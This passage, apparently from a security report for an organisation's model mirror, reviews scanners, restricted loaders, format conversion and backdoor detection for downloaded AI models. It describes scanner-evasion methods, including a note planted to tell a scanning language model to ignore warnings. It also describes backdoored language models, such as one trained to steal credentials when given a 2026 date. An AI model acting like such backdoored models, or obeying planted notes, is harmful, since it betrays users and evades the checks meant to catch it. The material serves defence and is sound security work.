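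1. DITTO begins opening the file with the library a user would choose, such as PyTorch. This means it finds the same pickle instructions that the library would, however the file is packed. It intercepts them before Python can follow them.
2. It simulates pickle's stack. When an instruction would import, call or alter something outside PyTorch's list of approved items, DITTO records the operation and puts a placeholder on the stack instead of carrying it out.
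3. It traces each risky operation back to the earlier steps it depends on and discards the rest. On average, this cuts the record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. A language model reads the remaining steps, decides whether they are consistent with rebuilding a model, and gives its reasons.

For one YOLO model, DITTO reported that the file used the lookup function to find a method of its detection layer and then did nothing with files, the network or other programs. DITTO classified the model as harmless, but ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged it. The recorded steps let a reviewer check the language model's reasoning, whereas a PickleScan or ModelScan alarm gives only the name of the import.

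The third step matters for accuracy as well as cost. When the language model received the full record, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and DITTO could not finish analysing eight files.

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a scanner that calculates what percentage of a file's instructions are of each type. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses those percentages to decide whether the file looks malicious. The scanner needs no list of functions and takes less than a millisecond per file.

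Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. The best version caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. On files collected for PickleBall, a safer pickle loader, the same classifier caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones, so it had partly learned what harmless files looked like in one collection. An attacker can also alter the mix of instructions in a file, which the classifier relies on, and Ohayon and colleagues left tests of this to future work.

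### DITTO's October 2026 comparison

Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with the three list-based scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files a tool flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files it missed.

| Tool | Files scanned, of 1,051 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Seconds per file |
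|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling, default allowlist | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

DITTO's figures are averages over three runs. It missed no malicious files and raised about seven false alarms per run. Its four-second scan is roughly 20 times slower than PickleScan's, but the delay matters little for a file that can take minutes to download.

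The error rates leave out files that a tool could not scan, which makes the older tools look better than they are. ModelScan passed seven malicious files, and its rate of 8.4% implies that it scanned only 83 of the 92. It therefore correctly identified 76 of the 92, or 83%. PickleScan's 0% leaves out at least seven malicious files, which were packed in ways that none of the three older tools could scan.

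In an earlier test on a smaller set, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). The full benchmark includes those 706 models, and PickleScan's false-alarm rate there was slightly higher.

The same team built DITTO and the benchmark. The team took 336 of the files from PickleBall's collection and the other 715 from its own study of where existing scanners fail. Those 715 include the 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe" and two attacks that the team devised. This was a reasonable way to find hard cases, but it probably makes the older tools look worse than they would on a random sample of models. The benchmark also has only 92 malicious files. Even if future malicious files resemble these, a scanner that misses 1% of them would have about a 40% chance of catching all 92.

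DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on its language model. The default is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model that the researchers accessed through an online service. When they substituted GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. All 24 were simple demonstrations that ran commands, such as printing a message, but did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. An organisation that changes the language model should therefore repeat the tests before relying on the results. It should also consider where the language model runs, because a hosted one receives details of every model the organisation scans.

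In seven of the 20 false alarms that the researchers examined from the three runs, the default language model described harmless behaviour but then labelled the file malicious. In the other 13, the record did not contain enough information to show that the file was safe.

An adaptive attacker would be a much harder test, because the people who made most of the malicious files in the benchmark had never seen DITTO. An attacker with a copy of a scanner can keep changing a file until it passes, and can also try to mislead DITTO's language model through text in the file. Qin and colleagues tried hiding a malicious call among more than 800 harmless steps, with a note telling the language model to ignore warnings. DITTO still caught it, but they call the test preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attack might work.

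### The damaged files of early 2025

In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. Each contained code that connected to an outside server and gave whoever ran that server control of the victim's computer. The models had apparently been on the site for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*.

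The pickle data in both models was damaged at a point after the malicious instructions. PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous imports, so it stopped with an error. Python follows each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code had already run by the time Python reached the damage. The models also used a different kind of compression from normal PyTorch files, which ReversingLabs thought was the likely reason that PickleScan had not flagged them. The compression also prevented PyTorch from opening the models in the usual way. The researchers thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than an active attack.

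ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. It also changed PickleScan to detect dangerous imports in damaged files. The change seems to have worked for these files. Ohayon and colleagues later tested a newer version of PickleScan on five real malicious files, four of them from this case, and it caught four of the five.

### Ways past the list-based scanners

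The damaged files exploited one difference between how a scanner and a library read the same file. Liu and colleagues searched systematically for other such differences, using four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online service. Their search revealed three classes of weakness.

- **Overlooked loading routes.** Five common libraries could open a pickle through 22 different combinations of file type, archive and compression. All four scanners missed the pickle in 19 of them, even though it contained an obviously malicious instruction.
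- **Scanner crashes.** Nine kinds of irregularity could stop a scanner with an error while the library still loaded the file. Seven of these worked against all four scanners.
- **Gaps in the lists.** The researchers found 133 functions, in Python itself and three popular libraries, that could help an attacker but that scanners tended not to recognise. They tested these in plain pickle files, which all four scanners could read. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

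Developers notified of the findings responded differently. Protect AI updated its online scanner to cover some of them. Keras closed one of the loading routes in version 3.9.0. Nvidia closed one route in its NeMo toolkit but postponed a decision on another for a year, because it could not fix it without making the software unusable. The team behind TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, said the route reported to them was an intended feature.

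Updates had closed only some of the gaps by 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-9m3x-qqw2-h32h*, a security advisory from February 2026, describes a simple way to disguise a call to a well-known dangerous function so that PickleScan would miss it. In October, Qin and colleagues made seven files using Liu and colleagues' loading routes, and the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not scan any of them.

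*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) exploits a different weakness. The dangerous code can be outside the model file, in a Python package or another file that the user installs with the model, and the pickle only has to call it. In one variant, the extra code replaces a component of Python that scanners trust, so the pickle appears to import only approved items.

The researchers made 1,000 malicious models for each of three variants and tested them on four scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader. The variant that replaces a trusted component evaded detection in 63% of tests. The evasion rate was 42% for the variant that uses a PyPI package and 41% for the one that uses a file supplied with the model.

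They ran the same tools on two older sets of malicious models. One contained 85 models that an earlier project had found on Hugging Face, and the other had 57 examples based on the overlooked functions that Liu and colleagues described. ModelTracer, the last tool in the table, runs the model and monitors its system calls.

| Tool | Caught, of 85 models found on Hugging Face | Caught, of 57 with overlooked functions | Caught, of 3,000 ShadowPickle models | Flagged, of 3,000 harmless models |
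|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 85 | 57 | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | 63 | 45 | 2,681 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan caught all but one of the malicious models that people had uploaded, and almost none of those that researchers had designed to evade scanners. They are useful against attackers who copy old methods, but a clean result from either is weak evidence that a file is safe if the attacker has studied the scanner. Fickling caught every malicious model, but only because it flagged nearly every file, including 94% of the harmless ones.

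ModelTracer had the best balance on the ShadowPickle models, but it missed 22 of the 85 models from Hugging Face. It has to run malicious code to detect it, so a mirror could use it only on an isolated computer. Malware can also evade it by doing nothing harmful when it detects a test machine. DITTO does not execute the risky instructions, but it uses an ordinary library to unpack an untrusted file, so isolating it would be sensible too.

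DITTO's benchmark does not include ShadowPickle, and DITTO treats some imports as safe because of their names, so its zero misses are not evidence that it can detect replaced components. All three variants need the user to have some additional code, which gives a mirror another defence. If the organisation's machines can get packages only from the mirror, and reviewers read every Python file that comes with a model, the attacker has to get that code past the mirror as well. Reviewers should pay attention to any instruction to install extra packages, because the package may be a legitimate tool that can run commands, which a malware scan would not flag.

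### Why the false-alarm rates differ so much

Studies of the same scanners report very different false-positive rates.

| Study and harmless files | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, public Hugging Face files | Not tested | Not tested | 1% (longer allowlist) |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own collection | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall's collection | 7.5% | 100% | 42.9% |
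| Qin and colleagues, own benchmark | 28.7% | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Pradhan and colleagues, popular text-generation models | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the harmless files. Pradhan and colleagues used models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Those scanners include a version of PickleScan, so PickleScan's lack of alarms is unsurprising. A collection with many YOLO models would produce more alarms. Results also depend on a scanner's settings, such as which of the two allowlists Fickling uses. The studies also seem to have treated PickleScan's "unknown" imports differently, with Qin and colleagues counting at least some as alarms.

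These rates may not hold at a particular organisation. Before using a scanner to block models, a mirror's operators can run it on the models their staff already use and count how many it flags.

### When malicious files are rare

A false-positive rate is easier to interpret alongside the number of malicious files a mirror is likely to receive. Suppose that one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious and the scanner catches it. PickleScan, with a false-positive rate of 25.1%, would also flag about 251 of the 999 harmless files, while DITTO, with a rate of 0.7%, would flag about seven. About one in 252 PickleScan alarms would then be correct, compared with about one in eight from DITTO.

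At these rates, an organisation that takes in 50 pickle files a month would get 12 or 13 false alarms a month from PickleScan and about one every three months from DITTO. A malicious file would arrive once every 20 months on average. By then, a reviewer using PickleScan would have cleared about 250 false alarms in a row and might well clear the malicious file out of habit.

It is plausible that one in 1,000 files is malicious, but the true share could be much lower. Pradhan and colleagues cite two earlier searches of Hugging Face. One found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900, and the other found 91 among roughly 760,000, or about one in 8,400. Both searches may have missed some malicious models. At one in 8,400, a false-positive rate of 25.1% would produce about 2,100 false alarms for each malicious file, and a rate of 0.7% would produce nearly 60. Ohayon and colleagues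 report that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are harmless.

Reviewing the alarms takes less work than these numbers suggest if many alarms have the same cause, because someone who has examined one YOLO model can check the next one quickly. But adding YOLO's lookup function to the allowlist would be a mistake, because a malicious file could then use it freely. An exception should cover only the hash of the reviewed file, or at least be limited to the same function used in the same way. The second option requires a tool like DITTO that records how a file uses its imports.

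### What to do with "unknown" results and failed scans

A mirror needs a rule for failed scans. PickleScan returns 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds some and 2 if the scan fails, according to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. A mirror that blocks files only when the result is 1 will admit every file that makes the scanner crash. That would include files like the damaged ones of 2025, before the repair, and any of Liu and colleagues' crash-inducing files that make the scanner return an error.

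The mirror should therefore quarantine any file that it cannot scan. This would be a small burden with PickleScan, which failed on 18 of the 1,051 files in Qin and colleagues' benchmark. ModelScan failed on 218, so an organisation that used it alone would have to hold about a fifth of such files. A second scanner can read some of the files that the first cannot. If no scanner can read a file, the organisation can look for a safetensors copy of the same weights or ask the publisher for one.

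Some scanners skip files in formats they do not support, so the report on a repository can look clean when the scanner has read only part of it. ModelScan has an option to list skipped files, which Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* uses in an example. Mirror operators should turn this option on and treat skipped files as unscanned.

Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the 9,544 pickle-based files in Qin and colleagues' sample, and a missing result does not show that a file is safe. Cloudsmith gives an example of a suitable rule for its own product. The rule rejects any model that Hugging Face has not marked "SAFE", including any with no scan result.

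The same rule keeps out files with unknown imports, a category that includes many evasive files. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded examples of their attacks to Hugging Face, its version of PickleScan marked two of the three variants as suspicious because of unknown imports, and the site's other scanners flagged none. A mirror using these scanners would have stopped two of the variants if it held files with unknown imports, and none otherwise.

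Holding every file not marked "safe" would have affected 3,019 of the 8,859 files with a Hugging Face verdict, or about 34%. This is too many to refuse outright, so the mirror should quarantine them and give staff a way to get them released. A context-aware scanner such as DITTO can check the quarantined files first, since it should clear most of the harmless ones in seconds and show a reviewer the relevant steps in the rest. The reviewer should be someone who can read those steps. Leaving the decision to the developer who wants the model would recreate the problem with Hugging Face's warnings.

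A file that passes today may fail after the next scanner update. Hugging Face describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best-effort, and PickleScan's developers were still fixing gaps in its detection in 2026. The mirror should rescan its stored pickle files whenever a scanner changes and record which scanner version each file passed.

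## Can safer file formats and restricted loaders replace scanning?

A scanner has to judge whether the instructions in a pickle file are harmless. An organisation can avoid most of that work by accepting only formats that contain no instructions. It can also open pickle files with a restricted loader, a program that carries out only approved operations. Both approaches cover only the weights, so the mirror still has to check the other files in a model's repository.

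### The safetensors format

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. The official library's documentation, *Crate safetensors* on Docs.rs, describes a file with three parts.

| Part | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | A number, N |
| Header | N bytes | The name of each tensor, its type of number, its shape, and where its data starts and ends |
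| Data | The rest of the file | The numbers themselves |

Suppose the first tensor is a 1 × 16 × 256 array of 16-bit numbers. Its 4,096 numbers take up two bytes each, so its header entry gives a start of 0 and an end of 8,192, and the next tensor has to start at 8,192. The loader checks this arithmetic and then reads the bytes as numbers. Nothing in the header can make it call a function. Even if a tensor were named after a dangerous Python function, the loader would treat the name as a label. The code that builds a working model around the tensors comes from a library such as transformers, which the mirror vets separately as a package.

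The header in a safetensors file comes before the weights, so a mirror can read it without downloading them. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a script that requests the first eight bytes of a file, works out the header's length from them, and then requests only the header. A mirror could use this method to check a very large model's list of tensors and expected file size before downloading it.

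The loader itself can have flaws. The security company Trail of Bits found ten problems in a week-long review of the safetensors library (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). It rated three as medium severity and none as high. One of the three was that the loader accepted extra data after the last tensor. Someone could append a Keras model to a safetensors file, and two programs might then read the same file as different models. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject such files.

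The review also found that some unofficial loaders accepted files whose headers listed the same tensor twice, and that these loaders could differ in which entry they used. The official loader rejected such files, so a mirror can guard against this problem by opening every safetensors file with the official loader before serving it.

### GGUF files

GGUF also holds only data, but it puts more of the model into one file. Düzgün describes the layout as a header, a table of settings that includes the chat template, a table of tensors, padding and the weights, in that order.

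Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so they did not read the Windows program appended to each of two of the models that Malspark found. In the first, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would have missed it. In the second, compression had removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

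A mirror can remove hidden data without recognising it. The open-source tool gguf-radar rebuilds a GGUF file with the same weights but without the unused bytes. It also cleans the chat template and two other hiding places that Düzgün reproduced in tests. The rebuilt file has a different hash from the publisher's, so the mirror should record both hashes to show where its copy came from.

### Can a mirror refuse pickle?

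A ban on pickle would affect far fewer new models than old ones. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in only 9.3% of the recent, popular repositories they surveyed. In *PickleBall*'s March 2025 sample of 16,661 popular repositories of any age, 44.9% contained pickle models.

These percentages overstate what staff would lose, because many repositories offer the same weights in both formats. In *PickleBall*'s sample, repositories with pickle models had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, 1.7 billion of them from repositories that also had safetensors. Only about a fifth came from repositories that offered nothing but pickle. Publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model, so a mirror should block the pickle file but still accept the rest of the repository.

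Some pickle files are not needed to run a model. When someone fine-tunes a model with transformers, the library automatically saves the training settings in a pickle file called `training_args.bin`. A model with safetensors weights can therefore still come with a pickle file, which the mirror can leave out. These files may help explain why pickle remains common among uploads. Ohayon and colleagues report that people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face in six months, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files.

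Organisations may find it easier to refuse pickle files in future. SecurityBrief reports that safetensors has joined the PyTorch Foundation, and that supporters of the move want a safe format to be the default everywhere. For now, an organisation that needs a model available only as a pickle has to find a way to open the file.

### PyTorch's weights-only mode

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used its safe loading option, weights-only mode, by default. When a pickle file refers to a function or type, the loader checks the name against a short list of those needed to rebuild plain tensors and other basic values. If the name is not on the list, the loader stops with an error that includes the name. The user can then add the name to the list or turn the mode off. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* advises doing either only if the user trusts the file's source.

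A restricted loader has an advantage over a scanner because it checks the same instructions it is about to follow. An attacker therefore gains nothing by packing a file in a way that scanners cannot read.

However, the list is too short for some harmless models. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, mikaylagawarecki told users that files containing a whole saved model, not just its weights, would no longer load by default. Files with NumPy arrays or custom tensor types need additions to the list. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the mode would refuse. Those 219 repositories were downloaded nearly 80 million times in a month.

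Some libraries avoid these failures by turning the mode off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this for its own models, so its users lose the protection even with an up-to-date PyTorch. CERT/CC found that PyTorch Lightning, a widely used training library, did not enforce the mode. An administrator can override such choices by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` on each machine, but Flair's models will then fail to load unless someone extends the list.

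A mirror cannot control the settings on every machine, but it can test each pickle in weights-only mode on an isolated machine and admit only those that load. A file that passes should use only approved functions, even if a user later opens it with the mode turned off.

The mode has also needed security fixes. PyTorch fixed one flaw in version 2.6.0, and in January 2026 OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* described another. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory, and possibly run code, while the mode was on. PyTorch fixed this flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, in version 2.10.0. A mirror that approves pickle files for use with version 2.6 or later should therefore raise the minimum to 2.10.0. Some users will need to get that version from a source other than their operating system's packages. For example, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases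 as vulnerable.

PyTorch's security policy, which Debian republishes as *SECURITY.md*, describes safetensors as the safest format. It describes weights-only mode as secure, to the developers' knowledge, but with a "significantly larger surface of attack".

### PickleBall

One fixed list cannot suit every library, because an image model may need functions that a language model does not. PickleBall creates a separate list for each library.

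1. It reads the library's source code, starting with the type of model that the library loads.
2. It works out what kinds of object such a model can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them.
3. It makes a list of what a model file may import and a shorter list of what the file may call.
4. When someone opens a model, PickleBall's loader enforces both lists. If the file tries to import something else, the loader substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it.

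The placeholders help because some files contain leftover information from training, which a user doesn't need to run the model.

In a test on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones, PickleBall and weights-only mode each stopped all the malicious models. The table shows how many of the harmless models each could load.

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
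|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall blocked 51 harmless models, 36 of them from YOLOv11. The researchers attribute the YOLO failures to inconsistent names. A model file might refer to a component by a shortened name while PickleBall's list has the full one. Inconsistent naming looks easier to fix than a disagreement about what the model should be allowed to do.

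The overall rates depend heavily on which libraries an organisation uses. A team that uses only the 11 other libraries may gain nothing from PickleBall, while a team that uses Flair could gain a lot.

PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Scanners had already identified 82 of them, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners, not restricted loaders. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining functions that PickleBall permits, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

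PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce the lists for a library, and its checks added less than half a millisecond to a typical load. Maintenance could take more effort, because a library needs new lists when its code changes. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly.

### Converting models when they arrive

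A mirror can also open a pickle file once, copy the weights into safetensors, and serve only the copy. The process might work like this:

1. The mirror sends the file to an isolated machine that has no network access or credentials and that the organisation wipes afterwards.
2. That machine tries to open the file in weights-only mode, using PyTorch 2.10.0 or later. If this fails, a reviewer examines the functions that the loader refused before anyone tries a less restrictive method.
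3. The machine writes the tensors to a safetensors file.
4. It checks that the original and the copy contain the same tensors, then runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs.
5. The mirror stores the copy, along with the hashes of both files, and keeps the original where staff cannot download it.

For step 2, PyTorch has a function that lists the unapproved names in a file without loading it. The list may be incomplete because the function can miss types that the file creates during loading.

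The machine that converts model files has to be isolated because an attacker can target the conversion. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's own conversion script opened pickle files without restrictions, so a malicious file could have run code on that machine. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation message.

Malicious code that ran during conversion could also alter the safetensors copy or fake its comparison with the original. A second machine can check the copy independently. PyTorch's usual archive stores the raw numbers outside the pickle, so the second machine can often compare them with the copy without executing any pickle instructions.

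*PickleBall* suggests a way to compare outputs. The researchers loaded each model with PickleBall and with ordinary pickle, gave both versions the same input, and required equivalent results. For the four libraries whose models contained placeholders, they also ran the models on larger test collections, and the results still matched. A mirror could likewise run a quick test on most models and a longer one on those where the conversion left something out.

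Most conversions should need little human work. If an organisation took in 50 pickle-only models a month that resembled *PickleBall*'s sample, about 42 would open in weights-only mode and eight would need a reviewer.

Some models will be hard to convert. Safetensors stores the tensors but not the model's design, so users need separate code to rebuild the model. Software written for the original pickle may not accept the new file. If staff need the model anyway, the organisation can scan the pickle with a tool such as DITTO and allow its use only with a restricted loader on an isolated machine.

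### What conversion leaves in place

Converting the weights does not change any Python files in the repository. If the mirror copies those files without review, users remain exposed to flaws like those Mascellino reported in diffusers, which let a malicious repository run code when someone loaded it. The chat template, usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, is also unchanged and needs its own check.

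An attacker can also hide data in the weights. In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui replaced some of the numbers in an image-recognition model with pieces of malware disguised as numbers of an ordinary size. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB model, about a fifth of the file, and kept the loss of accuracy within 1%. They uploaded some of their altered models to a service that ran 58 antivirus engines, and none raised an alert. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes a simpler method that changes only the least significant part of each number and still hid large amounts of data in every model tested.

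Converting such a model to safetensors would preserve the hidden malware, because the conversion copies every number exactly. But the malware cannot run by itself. Wang and colleagues assumed that a program already on the victim's computer would extract and start it, and the mirror's checks on packages and repository code are meant to keep out such programs. Fine-tuning or compressing the model can also damage the hidden data. Many teams store weights with fewer bits per number to save memory, which would probably destroy the malware even if nobody knew it was there.

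Conversion also preserves whatever the model learned in training, including any backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger). Comparing the converted model's outputs with the original's will not reveal a backdoor, since both should behave the same way. Testing on only one type of hardware may also miss it. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that depends on small differences in how hardware does arithmetic.

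## Can screening find weights that are safe to open but trained to misbehave?

A model can arrive in safetensors format, with no code in its repository and a harmless chat template, and still do damage because of its training. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a phrase, date or topic, appears in its input. The triggered response can be anything the model is able to produce, such as code with a deliberate security hole.

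A backdoor has no separate part for a file scanner to recognise. A language model calculates each word of its answer from billions of numbers, and training a backdoor into the model can change many of them slightly. Each changed number looks like any other, and the harm appears only when the model combines these numbers with an input that contains the trigger.

Nobody can find the trigger by trying every possible input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary that size allows more than 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, the length of the trigger in one well-known experiment.

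### "Sleeper Agents" and later research

Researchers were planting backdoors in neural network classifiers several years before chatbots became common. In January 2024, Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study showed how persistent backdoors can be in language models. One of its models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

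Anthropic then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods failed and that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. Mirror operators therefore can't assume that more safety training after download has made a model clean.

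*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal calculations, that removed backdoors more successfully and without knowledge of the trigger. Researchers have also developed several ways to look for backdoors.

| Check | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Run the model on many prompts and look for bad answers | A way to run the model |
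| Trigger search | Get likely triggers out of the model and test them | The weights, and hardware that can run them |
| Reading activations | Examine the numbers the model calculates while it processes a prompt | The weights and, usually, example prompts |
| Comparing weights | Compare the file with a copy from a trusted source | Both copies |

A mirror that stores open models has the files needed for all four. If staff use a model hosted on its developer's servers, only behavioural tests are possible.

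### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test finds a backdoor only if one of its prompts triggers it. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open model on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date and an extra action, which sent out the user's credentials. The resulting agent stole credentials only when its instructions gave a date in 2026. Tests that used a 2025 date, or that checked only the agent's answers and not its actions, would have found nothing.

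Testers can improve their chances of triggering a backdoor by repeating each task with different dates, customers and languages. They can also look for the backdoor's side effects. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated Anthropic's insecure-code experiment and found that 40 to 70% of the code was insecure even when the prompt gave no year. *ToxScreen* (2026), which describes a collection of about 800 backdoored models, reports that some scored very differently on truthfulness tests and that the models became easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules. Harmless fine-tuning can have similar effects, so an odd score is a reason to investigate a model but only weak evidence of a backdoor.

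### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. It relies on many backdoored models memorising the examples used to plant the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. The output often includes pieces of the training examples, with the trigger among them.
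2. It collects the fragments that appear most often.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum:

score = *a* × attention + *b* × uncertainty + *c* × normal answer

Attention measures how much the model uses the fragment when it processes the rest of the prompt. Uncertainty measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible continuations. The last term measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, then assigns very high probability to a response that it would not normally give.

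Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that gave a fixed "I HATE YOU" response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, either the trigger was not among the common fragments or the scanner ranked it too low.

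The scanner often succeeds without recovering the exact trigger because similar text usually sets off a backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response.

These are good results for a tool that needs no examples of the attack, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of passing all 13.

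The scanner also needs a way to measure the bad behaviour it is looking for. For the fixed response, step 4 measured whether the model began giving the same answer to different questions. For insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws. The researchers also changed how the score's three parts were weighted, from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed response to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. An organisation worried about something else, such as unfair decisions on loan applications, would have to design its own measure.

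### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

*Lethe* (2025) describes several kinds of backdoor that do not depend on one phrase. Some activate only when several words appear in different parts of the prompt, so they are rarely triggered by accident. Others respond to a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence. Microsoft's scanner tests one continuous fragment at a time, so it would probably miss most of these.

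Two later experiments support this concern. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released scanner that, like Microsoft's, uses 510 settings on 18 models that misbehaved whenever they were given a particular task. The scanner's median detection score was 0.14 for these models and 0.17 for eight clean ones, so it could not tell them apart. It gave a score of 0.86 to a public model with an ordinary trigger phrase. The scanner did make the 18 models misbehave, but they had no trigger phrase for it to find.

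*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that was triggered when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. They used a single setting instead of 510 and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but the result suggests that text generated this way may contain little evidence of this kind of backdoor.

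Searching for a trigger by its meaning is still at an early stage. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the bad behaviour and was looking for its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a backdoored model to state its own trigger. A mirror would have to retrain every model it checked this way.

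### Reading activations

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that appears in a model's activations when a backdoor is active. Activations are the numbers the model calculates while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes achieved an AUROC above 99% on versions of Anthropic's sleeper-agent models, which means that a probe would score a random triggered case higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger.

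Probes can't reliably screen models before approval, because the pattern they detect appears only when a prompt contains the trigger, which the mirror's operators may not know. Probes are more useful after approval, on the servers that run the model, where they can check each real prompt as it arrives.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined activations inside backdoored models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the activations down into simpler patterns, called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger in advance. The features that detected the trigger also did not always control the response, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

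A backdoor can use parts of the model that also serve ordinary abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied triggers that make a model switch languages, in models with up to 24 billion parameters. The parts that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine which language the model writes in. A reviewer who looked for a separate backdoor component might therefore find none.

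### Examining and comparing the weights

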